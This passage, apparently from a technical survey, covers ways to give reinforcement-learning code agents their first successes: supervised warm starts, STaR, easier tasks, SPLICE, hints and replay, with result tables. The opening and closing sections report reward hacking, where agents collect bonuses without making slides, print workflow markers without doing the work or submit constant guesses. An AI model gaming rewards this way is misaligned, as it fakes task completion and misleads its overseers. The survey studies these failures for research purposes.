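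By contrast, an agent that settles on logistic regression follows the instructions and earns its score honestly, so there is no obvious reason for that habit to spread into dishonest behaviour. Kumar and Arunachalam's agent is closer to the worrying case, because it learned to collect bonuses without making any slides, but they tested it only on presentations. Yang and colleagues trained a separate model for each task and measured its score only on that task. Neither experiment could have detected a change in the model's other behaviour.

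## Ways to obtain first successes without changing the reward

Partial-progress rewards are meant to let an agent learn from failed programs. The alternative is to supply some successes, so that the agent can learn from an ordinary reward for the task score. These successes can come from example solutions, easier tasks, a stronger model or the agent's own earlier attempts, although replaying its own successes can't help until it has had one. On software tasks, solutions from a stronger model have worked well, but they also bias the agent towards the methods they contain.

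### Supervised warm start

For a supervised warm start, researchers collect solutions from people or a stronger model and usually keep only those that pass the grader. They fine-tune the starting model to predict these solutions token by token, then begin reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model. For a prompt $s$ and an example solution $a^*$, the fine-tuning gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s)\right]$$

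The gradient of supervised fine-tuning on an example is the policy gradient with the example in place of the model's own response and the advantage fixed at 1. *S-GRPO* derives the same connection from GRPO's objective. Every example counts as a success, so the model doesn't need to produce any successes of its own.

One working program for the pizza task gives the model an example of how to complete all nine steps, including the right file name and column names, while workflow markers only indicate how far its own programs got.

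At the most basic level, examples teach the model format. *MemRetriever* (2026), which trains an agent to search a long-term memory, uses a warm start because an untrained model may often produce incomplete tool calls or invalid JSON (a structured text format), so its rollouts can't be scored. Once the model knows the format, reinforcement learning can improve its decisions.

A warm start sometimes makes training more stable without much improving final accuracy. The search agents in *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) reached about the same final accuracy with and without one. Without it, training occasionally collapsed into garbled output that the software could not execute, which never happened after a warm start. These agents could evidently learn without examples, so the result is weak evidence about models that almost always fail.

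Fine-tuning on more examples does not always improve final performance. *SPEAR* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on part of a mathematics dataset and used the rest for reinforcement learning. Final performance was best when 30% of the data went to fine-tuning. It may have declined beyond that point because of the additional fine-tuning itself or because fewer problems were left for reinforcement learning.

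A warm start can also improve the training reward without making the agent better at new tasks. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) trained Nemotron 3 Nano 4B with 300 steps of GRPO on customer-service tasks. Fine-tuning the model on an expert's solutions before GRPO raised the training reward but did not improve performance on held-out tasks. The paper hypothesizes that the solutions taught the model patterns specific to the training tasks, which GRPO then amplified. A warm start based on written critiques did about 5% better on the held-out tasks.

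In machine learning engineering, the examples can also tie a model to one scaffold, as happened when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on Claude's sessions.

### Fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning

Yang and colleagues tried four kinds of fine-tuning as alternatives to reinforcement learning and report that none worked as well:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains on example solutions.
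- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of solutions, one better than the other.
- Reward-weighted regression trains on sampled attempts and gives those with higher rewards more weight.
- STaR samples many attempts from the model, keeps the best and fine-tunes the model on them.

They give scores only for STaR, on the pizza task.

| Model | Pizza score |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.60 ± 0.08 |
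| After STaR, "top 50%" filter | 0.59 ± 0.12 |
| After STaR, "top 90%" filter | 0.62 ± 0.14 |

The differences are much smaller than the uncertainties, so STaR had no measurable effect. It is unclear whether the "top 90%" filter kept nine-tenths of the attempts or only the best tenth.

STaR is poorly suited to a cold start because it needs good attempts from the model itself. If one program in 128 is valid, 1,280 attempts produce about ten valid programs, and keeping the better half leaves about five to train on. Supervised fine-tuning on outside solutions avoids this limit, but Yang and colleagues do not report the scores from fine-tuning or where their examples came from.

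Their tests compare fine-tuning with reinforcement learning as ways to produce a finished agent. A warm start only has to make successes common enough for GRPO to learn from, which is easier than producing a finished agent.

In *When Every Rollout Fails*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuning both ways. They had Qwen3.5-122B-A10B attempt 3,200 software-repair tasks once each, then fine-tuned two much smaller models on its successful attempts. The table shows the percentage of problems each model then solved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues.

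| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 11.2 | 53.2 |
| GRPO only | 15.9 | 58.4 |
| Fine-tuning only | 21.5 | 57.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 24.4 | 59.9 |

Fine-tuning alone performed much better than GRPO alone for the weaker model and about the same for the stronger one. One would expect this if the examples mainly made up for missing successes. Doing both gave the best result for each model, so a method can be good preparation for reinforcement learning even if it performs worse than reinforcement learning on its own.

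The 11.2% for Qwen3-8B includes the effect of a small warm start. The released model solved 8.6% before Hou and colleagues fine-tuned it on successful attempts at up to 1,000 tasks, half of them software repair, to teach it the tool formats.

### Easier versions of the task

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* examines ways other than example solutions to help a model that never succeeds. Its task uses a star graph, which has several branches running outwards from a central point. The prompt lists which points are connected, and the model has to give the path from the centre to the end of one branch. The hard version, Degree-10-Path-10, has ten branches of ten points each. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved it, whether trained with plain reinforcement learning or with any of three more elaborate methods.

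Two of these methods reward individual steps of the model's reasoning. VinePPO runs several continuations from the points before and after a step, three in this study, and calculates

$$\hat A_i = V(\text{after step } i) - V(\text{before step } i)$$

where $V$ is the average reward of the continuations. If one of three succeeds before the step and two of three succeed after it, the step has an advantage of 1/3. If none ever succeeds, every step has an advantage of 0 − 0 = 0.

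The other step-level method, Progress Rewards, has a different model, called a helper here, write the continuations. The researchers tried helpers that could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard problems. With these helpers, about half of the steps or slightly more had non-zero advantages, but the learner still solved nothing, and its responses often degenerated into repeated text. The researchers suspect that the helpers were too unlike the learner. A faulty implementation is unlikely to explain the failures, because all the methods worked on a graph with three branches of three points, where the model succeeded about 20% of the time before training.

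Adding easier graphs to the training data worked, with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward and no change to the algorithm, but the result depended on which graphs the researchers added.

| Easier graphs mixed with the hard ones | Learned the hard task? | Behaviour on hard graphs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 branches of 5 points | Yes | Finds the path |
| 2 branches of 5 points | No | Often explores two branches, then answers |
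| 5 branches of 2 points | No | Shows no sign of backtracking |
| All three kinds | Yes | Finds the path |

When trained on graphs with two branches, the model learned a method that works on the easy graphs but fails on the hard ones. It only had to look up a connection in the list when each branch had two points. The researchers recommend including every available difficulty, because it is hard to predict which one will lead the model to learn the right skill. The five-by-five graphs clearly worked, since a model trained on them alone solved about 65% of the hard problems.

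### Easier tasks for code agents

The paper doesn't establish whether its result extends to code. The same procedure solves all its graphs, which differ only in size, but the pizza task has no smaller version of this kind. Removing most of the records would make programs run faster, but they would still have to complete the same nine steps. An experimenter could instead ask first for a file with the same probability in every row, and later for a trained classifier. The two-branch graphs suggest that this might fail because the agent would keep submitting constant files.

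The puzzles that Sun and colleagues used are more like the graphs, because a method for detecting one pattern helps with hundreds of others. Even so, training only on the unsolved puzzles needed partial credit to get started.

Some indirect evidence of transfer comes from software repair. Hou and colleagues divided their 3,200 training tasks by difficulty and measured how many of them Qwen3-8B solved before and after plain GRPO.

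| Difficulty | Tasks | Before | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 342 | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Medium | 1,087 | 0.5% | 10.9% |
| Hard | 1,771 | 0.2% | 6.4% |

At a success rate of 0.5%, a group of eight attempts contains a success only about 4% of the time, so much of the improvement on medium and hard tasks probably came from skills the model had practised on tasks it could already solve. Some lucky successes on those harder tasks must also have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

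Other developers order their tasks from easier to harder. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained a coding agent without a supervised stage, first on 1,000 repository tasks and then on 700 terminal tasks. The starting model's success rate was only slightly higher on the repository tasks, so the increase in difficulty was small.

Zhou and colleagues made machine learning tasks faster to attempt. Their system takes the structure of a real competition, applies it to a new subject and invents a hidden rule that links the data to the answers, with some noise. It then generates 50 to 200 records. They created new datasets because shrinking existing ones would change the test sets and make the leaderboards meaningless. Average execution time fell from almost 200 seconds to under 15.

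An experimenter can therefore run about 13 times as many programs in the same sandbox time. This helps if one program in several hundred is valid, but more attempts may not help if the model never tries the right approach. In a toy game from *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), a model has to enter a three-colour code. When the code was green-blue-red, the model entered it in 60% of its first attempts, and GRPO raised this to 100% within eight updates. When the code was red-red-green, groups of 256 attempts contained no success, and the success rate stayed at zero. The attempts are independent, so the model does not rule out codes that have already failed.

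A failed program can also serve as an easier starting point. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AceGRPO*, turn every program their agent runs into a new training task. If the program failed, the task is to repair it with the help of the error message. If it was valid, the task is to improve its score. The trainer then chooses starting points according to

$$P = \min(\sigma, \delta_{\max}) \times (1 - \mu)$$

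where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards, between 0 and 1, in the last group that began from that point, and $\delta_{\max}$ is a cap. If all eight repairs fail, $\sigma$ is zero and the starting point gets the lowest priority. If one of the eight is valid and scores 0.4, $P$ is about 0.13 (assuming the cap is higher). Starting points that the agent has not yet tried get a default value.

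The resulting 30-billion-parameter model made valid submissions on every task of MLE-bench Lite, but the untrained Qwen3-14B also did so in two scaffolds. This result is therefore not a test of the cold start.

*FC-SWE* (2026) does something similar for software repair. After a failed attempt, it resets the repository and tries again with the failed changes and the grader's feedback in the prompt. Both methods need a model that can use error messages. They are less promising for a three-billion-parameter model, since Yang and colleagues found that theirs had little ability to do this.

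### Complete solutions and hints

A warm start gives the model all its examples before reinforcement learning begins. Other methods provide help during training. When every attempt in a group fails, *S-GRPO* replaces one with a reference answer that earns the maximum reward of 1, which gives that answer a large positive advantage. The replacements stop once the model succeeds by itself. The paper tests this on questions about images, where one short reference answer is enough.

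*MAG* (2026) adds complete solutions to the groups of attempts used to train an agent that operates websites. The developers had GPT-5.5 attempt each of 407 training tasks twice and stored its verified successes, which covered 139 tasks. For those tasks, each group contained six of the agent's own attempts and one or two stored solutions. The other 268 tasks had no solutions to add because the stronger model had failed on them as well.

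GHPO, from Liu and colleagues, gives the model part of a solution instead. When all attempts at a mathematics problem fail, it adds the beginning of the reference solution to the prompt and lets the model continue. This improved results on six mathematics benchmarks by an average of about 5%. For the pizza task, the hint could be the opening lines of a working program, up to where it loads the data. The update would teach the model to finish such a program, but the model would still have to learn to write the opening lines without the hint.

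### SPLICE

Hou and colleagues developed SPLICE, in which a stronger model corrects part of the agent's own failed attempt. They used groups of eight, with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B as the stronger model. For each all-fail group, the method works as follows:

1. The trainer picks one of the failed attempts at random.
2. The stronger model reads the attempt and the grader's feedback, and chooses a point from which to resume. The possible points are four turns apart.
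3. The sandbox returns to its state at that point. The stronger model writes three alternative segments, each no longer than 30% of an average attempt.
4. The learner takes over after each segment and tries to finish the task three times.
5. Training discards segments that never led to a success and fine-tunes the learner on the rest, giving more weight to those that succeeded more often.

Groups with both successes and failures get an ordinary GRPO update. The value of segment $k$ is its success rate, $Q_k$. Its weight in the fine-tuning is

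$$q_k = \frac{e^{\tilde Q_k}}{\sum_l e^{\tilde Q_l}}$$

where $\tilde Q_k$ is $Q_k$ minus the average value of the segments that were kept, divided by their standard deviation.

One training task was to repair a division-by-zero error that occurred when a program saved an empty array. The learner's change fixed the reported example but not the underlying function, so one test still failed. The stronger model restarted from just before the learner's first edit and wrote three segments. The learner failed all three attempts after the first segment, succeeded once after the second, which investigated the error further, and succeeded every time after the third, which repaired the underlying function. Training used only the second and third segments, with weights of 0.12 and 0.88.

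SPLICE raised Qwen3-8B to 25.7% on SWE-bench Verified and Qwen3.5-9B to 61.2%, both 1.3 points above fine-tuning followed by GRPO. This lead is about as large as the variation between runs. The clearer advantage is that SPLICE took less time and needed less work from the stronger model, which writes only segments and only for groups that fail. These segments can still be up to about 26 turns long for Qwen3.5-9B, whose attempts average 84 turns.

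SPLICE's gain over plain GRPO is more certain. On training tasks that Qwen3-8B had failed before training, GRPO brought the success rate to 8.1% and SPLICE to 18.9%. ReLIFT, which requests complete solutions to failed tasks from the stronger model, reached 15.9%. ReLIFT obtained a solution in 55% of its requests, while SPLICE found a usable segment in only 31%, so the learner apparently gained more from a correction to its own attempt than from a whole solution.

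Checking the segments also mattered. When Hou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a single unchecked segment, its score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 25.7% to 21.2%. Letting the stronger model finish the attempts gave a score of 26.2%, which is not a clear improvement, and took four times as many turns from that model. Limiting segments to 10% of an average attempt's length lowered the score to 18.2%, probably because the learner was still too far from a solution.

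SPLICE fails if the learner cannot finish the task from any segment. It also needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, and up to nine extra attempts per failed group. A pizza agent that writes one program has no earlier turns to return to, but SPLICE could be adapted to keep the program's first lines, let a stronger model write the next few and have the agent complete the rest. Nobody has reported testing this on machine learning tasks with a model of three or four billion parameters.

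### Replay of rare successes

*ARPO* (2025), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, replays past successes. It stores successful attempts separately for each task, and if every attempt in a group fails, it replaces one with a stored success. *RLEP* (2025) also uses replay, adding stored successes to groups of new attempts at reasoning problems and calculating the advantages over the enlarged group.

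A single stored successful program gives all later batches something to learn from, even if every new attempt fails. But the store is empty until the agent first succeeds.

Stored attempts also come from an older version of the model or from another model, which complicates the limit that PPO and GRPO place on each update. *MAG* addresses this by recalculating the probability of its stored solutions under the current agent at the start of each training round.

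In the Stanford course project, the first version of replay accepted any valid submission with a score of at least 0.5. These included programs that gave every request the same probability and therefore scored exactly 0.5. The student later accepted only scores above 0.5.

| Scores accepted | Source of replayed programs | Training steps listed | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | Previous update | 1 | 0.567 |
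| Above 0.5 | Whole store, sampled evenly | 85 | 0.629 |
| Above 0.5 | Previous update | 100 | 0.630 |

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the course report lists only one training step for the low-scoring run, and the saved settings do not record whether a score of exactly 0.5 was accepted. The student worked out afterwards from the code whether it was.

Constant guesses would be harmful because the reward formula scores them almost as high as trained classifiers and far above failures. Suppose a group contains six failures at −9.8, a replayed constant guess at 0.5 and a trained classifier at 0.63. The constant guess has an advantage of 1.72 and the classifier 1.75, so the update favours both almost equally. If replay supplies constant guesses in every batch while classifiers remain rare, the agent will mostly learn to guess.

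Trivial submissions are easy to exclude on the pizza task because their score is known in advance. For other metrics, the experimenter would first have to calculate it. Even a good filter favours whatever the agent found first. With the stricter filter, the Stanford agent reached about the same score as in its main run.

### Comparison of the methods

Researchers can combine these methods with each other and with partial-progress rewards, as the Stanford project did. In the table, "zero successes" means the model has never solved the target task.

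| Method | What it requires | Works from zero successes? | Bias it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised warm start | Working solutions from people or a stronger model | Yes | Towards the methods and scaffold in the examples |
| STaR | Good attempts by the model itself | No | Towards what the model already does |
| Easier tasks | Related tasks that the model sometimes solves | Yes, if the skill transfers | Towards shortcuts that work only on easy tasks |
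| Repairing failed programs | A model that can use error messages | Yes, if repairs sometimes succeed | Towards small changes to the first attempt |
| Complete solutions added to failed groups | A verified solution for each task | Yes | Towards the added solution |
| Hints in the prompt | Part of a working solution | Yes, if the model can finish it | Towards relying on the hint |
| SPLICE | A stronger model and an environment that can return to earlier states | Yes, if the learner can finish from a segment | Towards the stronger model's approach |
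| Replay | At least one stored success | No | Towards early successes, including weak ones |
| Workflow markers | A known sequence of steps, and failures that reach different points | Yes | Towards the expected workflow, or towards printing markers without doing the work |
| Fraction of tests passed | Several tests, and programs that run far enough to pass some | Yes | Towards easy tests and placeholder programs |
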